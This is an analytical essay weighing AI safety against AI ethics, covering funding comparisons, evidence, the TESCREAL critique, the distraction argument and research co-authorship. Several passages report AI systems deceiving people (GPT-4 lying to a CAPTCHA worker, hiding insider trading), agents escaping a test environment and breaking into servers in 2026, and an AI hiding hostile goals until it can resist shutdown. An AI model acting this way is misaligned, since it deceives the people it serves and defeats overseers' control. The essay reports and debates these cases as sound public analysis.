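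A funder also needs to know how much of each harm money can prevent. Suppose $100 million would repair the program in half of the hospitals and save 10,000 patients. The same sum would pay for AI safety research that reduces the risk of extinction, but nobody knows by how much.

| Chance of extinction | Share of that danger the research removes | Expected deaths prevented | Better use of the $100 million |
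|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 800,000 | Safety research |
| 1% | 0.0125% (1 part in 8,000) | 10,000 | Equal |
| 1% | 0.001% (1 part in 100,000) | 800 | Hospital program |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 80 | Hospital program |
| 1 in a million | All of it | 8,000 | Hospital program |

Anyone who puts the chance at 1% will therefore prefer safety research even if it removes only a tiny part of the danger, while anyone who puts it at one in a million will prefer the hospitals even if the research works perfectly. Money given to reduce the danger could also increase it. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation with Torres, Gebru says that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. Money like this could speed up the race to build powerful AI.

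Most present harms don't kill anyone, which makes the comparison harder. The funder has to judge how many of these harms are as bad as one death, and no experiment can settle that. Suppose the faulty program instead wrongly stops the benefits of 2 million people, and $100 million would restore them for half of those people. The repair is worth as much as saving 10,000 lives if the funder thinks 100 such losses are as bad as one death, but only 1,000 lives if the funder thinks it takes 1,000 losses.

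The result also depends on whether people who don't yet exist count. Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, and each counts as much as a life today. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of about a million lives. Research that removes 1% of that risk saves slightly more than 10,000 lives in expectation, just above the figure for the hospitals. Longtermism can thus reverse the ranking when the probability of extinction is tiny. In the table's first row, safety research saves 80 times as many lives as the hospitals even if only people now alive count. Häggström still considers the longtermist argument valid, but he has become less keen on using it in public debate.

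Critics often have in mind arguments based on tiny probabilities. Gebru recalled someone telling her, more than ten years earlier, that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on, because there would be so many people in the future. She thought this was ridiculous. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that philosophers close to effective altruism usually treat such conclusions as an unwelcome paradox, called Pascal's mugging, and look for a way out. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI generally expect very powerful systems soon, and don't rearrange their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Gebru's story shows that the argument did circulate, but refuting it doesn't refute someone who thinks the chance is 1% or 10%.

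Some ethicists reject the whole procedure. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, object to the probabilities. Anyone can estimate the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but the probabilities given for the arrival of human-level AI come from asking experts for their opinion of something that has never happened. Multiplying such an opinion by 8 billion gives an exact-looking number and hides how little anyone knows. They also suspect that these calculations favour dangers with a short and simple chain of causes. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, and weak democracies might then fail to cooperate against some later catastrophe, but nobody knows how to put a figure on that risk, so the calculations tend to omit it.

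Their deeper objection is that, on many ethical theories, people have basic rights that benefits to others cannot outweigh. A hospital, for example, owes its patients a program that works, and a larger danger elsewhere does not excuse it from that duty. Müller and Spielkamp invoke Kant, who held that a person's worth is not a quantity that can be added up and weighed against present duties.

Not knowing the probability of extinction is also no reason to assume that it's low, and a belief in rights doesn't make extinction less pressing. If a company's own staff think that its product has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the company is imposing that chance on 8 billion people who never agreed to it, and those people can object without multiplying probabilities by deaths. Respect for rights does rule out arguing that the patients can wait because extinction would be worse. But it doesn't settle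 how a government with one budget should divide it between duties that all cost money. Müller and Spielkamp allow some use of figures here, as they are willing to borrow quantitative methods so long as justice and autonomy aren't neglected.

### Past cases and forecasts

The result in the example depends mostly on the probability of extinction, the figure with the poorest evidence. AI ethics researchers can cite specific cases of harm. In 2020 police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because face recognition software had matched him to someone else. After another false match they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking, and held her for 11 hours. By August 2023 the city faced three lawsuits over such arrests, according to Rolling Stone India. Researchers can also cite experiments on live products. Twitter's ethics team studied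 a randomised trial with nearly 2 million accounts and found that the site's algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. In Canada it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%.

AI safety relies more on forecasts and on tests of models. The most ambitious forecast, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, compared trends in computing with estimates of what the human brain does. Its middle estimate for AI that transforms the world was around 2050, though the range was very wide. By 2024, as Häggström describes, estimates in and around the leading laboratories had often shrunk to less than ten years. A forecast that moves by decades within four years isn't a measurement like an error rate. Still, the estimates moved in the worrying direction because models had improved faster than people expected. Bengio told Democracy Now! that this rapid improvement had changed his own mind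 after he tried ChatGPT.

Tests of models come closer to ordinary evidence. In one, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. In another, it acted on inside information in a simulated trading firm and hid this from its manager. Häggström calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless, but worries about what a larger model could do with the same ability to deceive.

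Silva criticises the kind of evidence that safety researchers accept. In an analysis of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, which are scores computed from a model's output. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, against 78% of ethics papers. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, using a definition of safety that centres on misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so this gap was likely. The reliance on automated metrics is the more serious criticism, because a test score can show that a model will deceive someone in a made-up office, but researchers have to observe real users to find out what happens to people.

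People in AI safety answer that it would be absurd to wait for a documented case of human extinction, since nobody will ever have one. Tegmark makes a better argument that doesn't depend on forecasts. In the United States, a company must convince government experts that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and he wants a similar rule for high-risk uses of AI. The burden of proof would then lie with the company, and the regulator wouldn't have to estimate the chance of disaster. Such a rule is harder to apply to the risk of an AI takeover, because a laboratory can't run a trial of one the way a drug company tests a medicine on volunteers. The laboratory can only test for warning signs and argue about what they mean.

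Since the break-ins of 2026, AI safety campaigners can also point to documented cases of AI agents acting against instructions outside the laboratory. Loss of control over particular programs is therefore a present harm, though estimates of the chance of extinction remain as uncertain as before. AI ethics has much stronger evidence for its concerns, but that evidence records past events and was never meant to measure the chance of something new.

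### What AI systems can do

Many in AI ethics doubt that AI is capable enough to be dangerous in the way its makers claim. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst, 2022) is the most careful statement of this doubt, and it is about ordinary products. It argues that critics and lawmakers tend to assume that an AI product does what its seller promises, and then debate whether that is a good thing. Many products don't work. Some are built for impossible tasks, such as recognising a criminal by his face. Others contain engineering mistakes or break down in unfamiliar conditions, and some sellers make false claims. A debate about the dangers of highly capable AI does little to help someone who loses a job or a benefit because a program doesn't work.

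In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna extend the same suspicion to chatbots, which they call "synthetic text extruding machines". They think people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse make the same mistake about the technology. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's ethics team, and her colleagues call large language models "spicy autocorrect". In 2023 Whittaker told Fast Company that there was no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large models, and that people could still unplug the servers.

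The argument for existential risk concerns what a machine does, so it doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. Häggström gives reasons to think that machines far more intelligent than humans are possible. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and it would be bizarre if that had happened to yield the best possible mind. Engineers can imitate evolution and can also use the brain as a model. Unplugging the servers might not work, because an AI with hostile goals would have reason to hide them until it was strong enough to resist. If it lacked hands, it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Häggström answers the complaint that this is science fiction by pointing out that a moon landing in 1969 would have sounded like science fiction in 1920.

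These are good reasons to think such machines are possible, but they are little help in predicting when anyone could build one. The comparison with animals that safety campaigners often make has the same limit. The guest in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that lions are stronger than people but cannot stop us from caging them, because they can't predict our tricks or understand how a rifle works. That may be a fair picture of life alongside a superintelligence, but it assumes a being as far above us as we are above lions, and sceptics dispute that anyone is about to build one.

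Some sceptics describe AI models as machines that only produce plausible text. That view has been hard to maintain since 2026, when hundreds of agents worked together to get into another company's servers.

Raji and colleagues' argument still holds fairly well. The agents got out of a test environment that OpenAI believed it had closed, so by the company's own standard the product did not work. A system can be both very capable and badly broken, which is roughly what people in AI safety have been afraid of. The advice never to take a seller's word for what a product does also applies when the seller says it is under control.

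### Where the danger comes from

People who agree that a system is dangerous may still disagree about the cause. In June 2026 Hinton told Fortune (2026) that everybody was pursuing more intelligence, but that there is a lot more to a being than intelligence. He wanted developers to make beings "that care about us". On this view, the danger comes from the machine's goals, and the solution is to give it better ones.

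Whittaker thinks the problem lies with the companies. She told Fast Company that a handful of corporations decide which technologies exist, what they do and whom they serve, and that ghost stories about conscious machines distract people from this. The writer Cory Doctorow makes the same point with the term "reverse centaur" (Salon, 2026). In automation theory, a "centaur" is a person assisted by a machine. In a reverse centaur, the machine directs the person, as with workers at Amazon or Uber whose pace and pay depend on an algorithm. Such an algorithm may do exactly what the company wants, so aligning an AI with its owner's goals doesn't protect people whom the owner is willing to harm.

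Bengio's explanation of the safety problem brings the two accounts closer together. He told Democracy Now! that society would like companies to provide useful goods but cannot simply order them to. Instead, it lets them pursue profit within the law, and they find loopholes or lobby to change the law. An AI system might likewise follow the letter of its instructions but defeat their purpose. If he is right, a company and a badly designed AI go wrong in much the same way, and a company in a hurry is more likely to build such an AI.

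Even so, neither remedy covers both problems, because each side tends to leave out a cause that the other is right about. A few companies could become more powerful than they are now if their machines obeyed them perfectly. A publicly owned laboratory with fair wages and no shareholders could still lose control of a machine after giving it the wrong goals.

The choice of cause affects which laws people ask for. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, warns that if politicians treat every concern as a matter of safety, they will produce standards, audits and reports but leave alone the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable. Chen, policy director of Data & Society, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s President Truman's administration promoted racial equality as a right to safety from "lawless violence".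 Murakawa argues that this made "lawful" violence look legitimate, so reformers modernised the police while the prisons grew. Chen acknowledges that President Biden's order on AI, though issued under the heading of safety, did deal with housing, work and education.

People on the safety side have the opposite complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "Scoping Argument". The complaint is that ethics researchers criticise whole social systems, and their recommendations are often hard for engineers to act on. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right and still leave the people who train a model not knowing what to change.

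This is true of some papers, but there are many counterexamples. *Gender Shades* reports an error rate for each group, which is about as specific as a target can be. Müller and Spielkamp list tools for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights. They also list tests of chatbots before elections in Germany and Switzerland, in which AlgorithmWatch found that safeguards against misinformation failed to protect regional candidates. Silva looks at the frameworks in which AI companies name the abilities that would oblige them to take extra precautions. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no trigger for discrimination. A company could add a threshold for models that perform worse for some racial groups. NVIDIA's framework already requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

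Sometimes the remedy has to come from someone other than an engineer. Rolling Stone India reports that an older Black woman in Los Angeles, identified by the pseudonym Mellow, could not get housing because a computer system had given her the wrong "vulnerability index". Her appeals failed until she cornered a city official at a public event, who approved a review that got her a place. She needed a person with the power to overrule the score. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which Petty recommended as a model, includes a human alternative among its five principles.

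AI safety researchers can't fairly criticize AI ethics for vagueness, because their own aims are vague too. "Beings that care about us" is not a specification, and Häggström admits that nobody has presented a convincing plan for aligning a superintelligence. Both fields have some exact tools, but these cover only a small part of their very large aims.

### Motives and ancestry

The bitterest disagreement is about why people want to build general AI or fear it. Gebru and Torres say that both groups have drawn on the same seven ideologies. They named the bundle TESCREAL after the initials:

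- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which emerged in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: a version of transhumanism centred on the intelligence explosion.
- Cosmism, in its modern form: humanity's successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, whose members try to think and decide better.
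- Effective altruism and longtermism.

Torres was a longtermist for many years and knows most of these circles from the inside. In a conversation that Truthdig published, Torres and Gebru begin their case with the people who appear in several of them. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with a leading effective altruist organisation.

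Transhumanism also has roots in eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Some wanted to go beyond perfecting humans, and developed the idea of a superior species that would come after us. From the 1970s, genetic engineering and other new technologies seemed to offer a quicker way to create such a species, and modern transhumanism grew out of that hope. Torres argues that the eugenicists' attitudes survived along with the idea, and cites leading longtermists who have approvingly quoted Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist.

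Gebru then connects this history to AI through Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and also wrote a Cosmist manifesto. She concludes that he wants AGI in order to create beings that are no longer human. "Doomers" expect AGI to kill everyone, while "accelerationists" want it as fast as possible. According to Torres, both imagine the same future of immortality and space colonies, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill us before we get there.

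DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes that the prejudices of past eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because no one can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. That engineering argument is sound whether or not the AGI movement has any connection to eugenics.

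Critics can make the same point against the rest of the thesis. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* calls it a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by where it came from. By the thesis's reasoning, the post argues, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist too. Whether a machine can escape human control depends on the machine and its safeguards, not on the record of whoever first raised the question.

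Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is useful up to a point. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about elections and free speech, and an outsider may likewise notice what Yudkowsky shares with the investor Marc Andreessen. Both believe that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks sick children whom AI could save will die if it is delayed. Andreessen even proudly called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Many effective altruists, however, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about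 whether AI might in fact drive us extinct within 30 years. People who believe this worry about AI, while others worry more about climate change.

Häggström used to find the pairing of doomers with accelerationists absurd. He now thinks it has some merit, because the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and stayed in the AI race. Torres expects safety campaigners to join the race too, as soon as they believe the alignment problem has been solved. This is the most useful part of the thesis, because it predicts what people will do and could turn out to be wrong.

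Both sides speculate about motives. Häggström suggests that many ethics researchers see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and find it hard to make sense of a danger that would strike everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. His suggestion has the same weakness as the TESCREAL thesis, because people can doubt a claim for poor reasons and still be right.

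Background matters when a claim rests only on someone's judgement, as estimates of the chance of extinction do. If a hundred people give similar figures after years of reading the same books, taking money from the same donors and talking mostly to each other, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred strangers. The history that Gebru and Torres have collected is a reason to discount such estimates, but not to discount the messages that investigators read after the break-in at Hugging Face, which anyone can check without knowing that history.

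## Does talk of extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

Gebru's complaint to CNN was a version of the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk takes attention, money or political will from present harms. The editors of *Nature* had made the same case in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", unlike serious discussion of actual risks (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). In September, Albergotti (2026) warned in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* that people who blindly believe AI could kill everyone will miss real dangers to the economy and society.

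The argument combines several claims, and some may be true while others are false. Warnings of extinction might make the public care less about present harms. They might attract money that would otherwise pay for work on those harms. They might also push those harms off governments' agendas. Companies might encourage the warnings because they profit from the fear.

### What the public worries about

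Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how such talk affects the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the first half of 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

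Participants then rated each kind of harm. In the first experiment, they rated whether AI could cause it; in the second, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be; and in the third, all three. If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, participants who had just read such warnings should have rated those harms lower. The table shows how much their ratings of present harms changed.

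| Question about present harms | Participants | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | 3,000 Americans (February) | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | 4,800 Americans (June) | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | 4,800 Americans (June) | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons (May) | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
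| How likely are they? | 4,800 Americans (June) | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large is the impact? | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons (May) | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large is the impact? | 4,800 Americans (June) | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. Without the adjustment, three or four of the 69 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

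Six of the seven changes are upward, though only the one from February is clearly more than noise. The single fall, in perceived impact, just misses the threshold. In June, Hoes and Gilardi put the same question to a larger sample and found a small rise, so the fall in May was probably chance, though it is hard to be sure because half of the participants in May were British and everyone in June was American. The paper's title and parts of its text are a little firmer than these results. In places, Hoes and Gilardi state without qualification that warnings of extinction do not reduce concern about present harms, but at the end of their results they say only that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction.

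The headlines about existential risk did raise participants' rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Participants still thought AI more likely to cause present harms. They rated the impact of the two kinds of danger about equally, which would be surprising if they were picturing the end of humanity.

A much smaller survey, run as a project for an AI safety course, points the same way. Among its 82 respondents, those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about bias, though the link was weak (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). People who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about bias afterwards, and they gave more support to policies against it. Asking about bias first did not raise support for safety policies. With so few respondents and several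 outcomes measured, the one effect found, greater support for policies against bias, could easily be due to chance.

Warnings of extinction also may not hold the public's attention long enough to crowd out other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public engagement with AI governance, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained campaigns because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. People become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

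None of this settles how editors, legislators or funders respond. Participants in an experiment can rate every danger nine out of ten, but editors have limited space and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions just after people had read five headlines, rather than after years of news coverage, and they did so two years before the break-ins of 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

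### Where the money goes

To support their version of the argument, Müller and Spielkamp write that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The figure comes from an outside tally of the funder's public grant database and covers every AI safety grant since the organisation's founding in 2017. A reader could take it for a recent sum because it appears alongside grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023. The total was about 12% of everything the funder had given away. In 2023 it spent about $46 million on AI safety.

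Funding has since grown, and the old total now understates Müller and Spielkamp's case. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own figures for technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, which is more than the entire old total. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

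The nearest equivalent for present harms is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, launched in October 2025 with a promise of $500 million over five years. According to the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, the money is for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, including efforts to protect artists' work from theft and to hold companies to high standards when they use software to decide who gets credit. The promised funding averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed three and a half times that amount to AI safety in 2025 and is likely to commit at least ten times that amount in 2026.

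Individual grants differ even more. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2026 that Humanity AI's first round came to $18 million. The website Causeartist (2026) lists DAIR and the AI Now Institute among nine organisations that received $500,000 each. Resolution's grant is 320 times as large as DAIR's.

These ratios are rough. The ten foundations also make separate grants, and nobody has added up university and government spending on fairness research on the same basis. But some of Humanity AI's money goes to work that few people would call AI ethics, such as advising institutions on responsible AI adoption. Still, no plausible correction would make the two sums equal. AI safety has far more philanthropic money, and its lead is growing.

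But a large gap doesn't show that one field took money from the other. That would be true only if donors to AI safety would otherwise have paid for audits of face recognition or unions of content moderators. Coefficient Giving's other large causes are biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, and it says it is increasing its spending on all of them this year. If it stopped funding AI safety, the money would more probably go to those causes than to DAIR. Humanity AI also appeared more than two years after the extinction statement, when warnings about superintelligence were widespread. Without those warnings, its founders might have promised more, but they might also have promised less, since the warnings helped to make AI a subject that foundations felt they had to deal with.

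The two sets of donors overlap a little. The Packard Foundation co-founded Humanity AI, and its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from several countries. In the other direction, Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises $10–30 million from Coefficient Giving for work on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. That is at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year.

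Funding for AI safety could also draw people away from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to pay higher salaries "to compete for top talent". An institute that depends on grants of half a million dollars cannot match those salaries, so a young researcher who cares about both subjects has a strong financial reason to choose safety. This seems the most plausible way for AI safety to weaken AI ethics, but it remains a guess until somebody tracks the careers of such researchers.

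Public money is harder to sort. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy helped to decide what a public agency studied, but by adding money for a safety programme. A cut in bias research to pay for that programme would be much better evidence that talk of extinction diverts money from present harms.

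### What governments dropped

A funder can add a programme without closing another, but a government office usually has a short list of priorities. Müller and Spielkamp describe how AI safety gained influence over such lists in Washington. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a year of "Insight Forums" with outside experts. This is good evidence that the movement had access to an important office. But Müller and Spielkamp give no example of Heinrich then dropping work on present harms, which would be evidence of distraction.

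Britain and the United States both created AI safety institutes in 2023, when fear of extinction was at its height. Officials promised that the institutes would cover every kind of risk. Chen recounts that Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety in a November 2023 speech as the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats against individuals and vulnerable groups. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his country's institute would look at "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones.

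On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start.

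People who work on present harms believed that something had changed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain and asked whether anyone in government still had a plan for such cases. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) replied in effect that his own department did. He named its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, and its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI safely. He gave no budget for either.

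When the institute changed its name, it dropped bias but kept loss of control, the central worry of AI safety. Kyle wrote in the same letter that dangers may come from AI models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The institute's first grant fund offered up to £200,000 per project for research that included the "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In July 2025 the institute also helped to launch an international programme of alignment research.

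That is the best evidence for the distraction argument in government, but it can be read in two ways. If Hogarth was right, the institute never paid much attention to bias, whatever Sunak had promised, and present harms lost out in 2023, while ministers were listening to warnings of extinction. If Sunak meant what he said, the institute dropped bias only in 2025, when the reasons given were crime, national security and economic growth. The timing suggests that wider politics caused the change. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had called for less regulation of AI, and the United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration, as Fortune (2025) reported. The AI Now Institute, an AI ethics organisation, blamed the change on a growing interest in using AI for defence.

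British politicians had used the distraction argument themselves. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, by which it meant cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation. This list is close to the one the Security Institute later adopted, and it doesn't include discrimination. When people tell a government to focus on present harms instead of extinction, the government will probably decide which harms count.

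In the United States, both the AI safety and AI ethics communities lost government support. Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and Axios (2025) reported a week later that the American safety institute faced mass dismissals. In March, according to Biometric Update, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. FedScoop reports that the Commerce Department then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

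President Trump went further against AI ethics in his plan for AI by telling NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its guidelines on managing AI risk, according to Brookings. At the end of May 2026, NIST removed "safety" from the name of the consortium of outside partners that had advised the old institute. The National (2026) reported that the consortium will now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption".

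When "safety" fell out of favour in Washington, so did fairness, and commercial and strategic rivalry replaced both. If the two causes had been competing for a fixed amount of political attention, fairness should have gained from safety's decline. The episode gives further support to Chen's warning against grouping every concern about AI under "safety", because a government hostile to that label can reject all of them at once.

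In at least one case, alarm about extinction may have helped efforts against present harms. After the pause letter of March 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own letter. They were sceptical of the pause letter's claims about existential risk but agreed that the matter was urgent, and their letter possibly sped up the European Union's AI Act. The Act has rules against discrimination as well as rules for the most capable models.

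### Do companies profit from fear?

Müller and Spielkamp explain why extinction is a convenient danger for a company to worry about. If the company keeps its superintelligence under control, its profits are safe, and if it fails, everyone dies and profits no longer matter. The danger doesn't reduce what investors earn now in either case, and a company that pays for safety research looks responsible. A complaint about manipulative chatbots, by contrast, concerns a product already on sale.

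That gives companies a reason to prefer one danger to another, but many critics go further and say that companies spread fear to promote their products. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* made this argument in September 2026, after the resignation of Jacob Coxon. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public while spending borrowed money on data centres, so they gained from making their products sound all-powerful. They were also struggling to finance and build the data centres, so a slower race would suit them. GZERO Media acknowledged that the companies had some legitimate concerns too.

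On this account, companies gain both from frightening people into investing and from slowing down, which makes the theory hard to refute. Their past behaviour is more informative. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, Sam Altman called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, years before he had a chatbot to sell. He has since become more optimistic in public. If fear sold chatbots, one would expect him to have become more pessimistic. Dario Amodei of Anthropic still puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and his company has grown anyway. But people in the industry disagree. Peter Thiel, who has invested in OpenAI and several other AI companies, was among the first to warn that regulation driven by fear could do more harm than good.

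The events of 2026 fit the marketing theory poorly. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, points out that OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. A company that wanted to look powerful might welcome a story about its agents' hacking skill, but probably not one about its failure to notice the attack. Singal also reports that OpenAI decided in late September not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. A sceptic can answer that "too dangerous to sell" is a boast, and that another break-in just before a stock market launch would have cost more than a delay. Even so, OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned, which is more than it gave up by signing the extinction statement in 2023.

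Companies' requests to lawmakers are a better test of their sincerity than their statements to the press, since a company that only wanted publicity would issue warnings and resist any rule that cost it money. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for slower development in both the United States and China. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. President Trump rejected the idea at once because he feared losing America's lead to China, so the companies never had to show that they would accept a binding limit. Amodei admitted that getting China to slow down would be difficult, and a promise to slow down if a rival does requires nothing of a company until the rival agrees. Outside evaluators are a harder test of sincerity, because a company can let them in without waiting for Trump or China.

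Fear of AI may be more useful to companies as an excuse for racing to build it than as an advertisement. New Humanist describes executives who believe their own superintelligence will save humanity and a rival's will destroy it. In 2016 Musk accused Google DeepMind of wanting "one mind to rule the world", and he now says people can trust his own company to build a superintelligence. Someone who reasons this way can sincerely fear superintelligence and still race to build it.

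Whether or not the executives are sincere, their proposals support Müller and Spielkamp's narrower point about which dangers companies choose to discuss. Testing whether a model can break into a server may make everyone safer, including data workers and artists. But neither such tests nor a slower AI race would require a company to pay its data workers more or license the pictures it trains on.

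## How separate are the two research fields, and whose harms does each study?

Companies have their own reasons for choosing which dangers to talk about, so published research is a more useful record. Papers name their authors, and anyone can count who wrote with whom and about what. Three pairs of researchers have done this for AI safety and AI ethics, and each pair found a divide. Its size depends a good deal on how they sorted the papers.

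### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked any two people who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. It was 83.1%.

To see what this number means, suppose there are eight researchers, four in safety and four in ethics, and ten pairs of them have written together. Four pairs are within safety, four are within ethics, and two have one researcher from each field. Eight of the ten pairs are within one field, so homophily is 80%. If the researchers picked co-authors at random, we would expect only about 43%, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs are within one field.

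Now suppose that both crossing links belong to Maya, who works on both subjects. She has written with two people in safety and two in ethics, and she counts as a safety researcher because slightly more of her work is about safety. If she counted as neither, only six of the ten links would join two people in the same field, because the other four are hers, and homophily would drop to 60%. The same network can look like two closed camps or like two camps connected by one person, depending on how Maya is classified.

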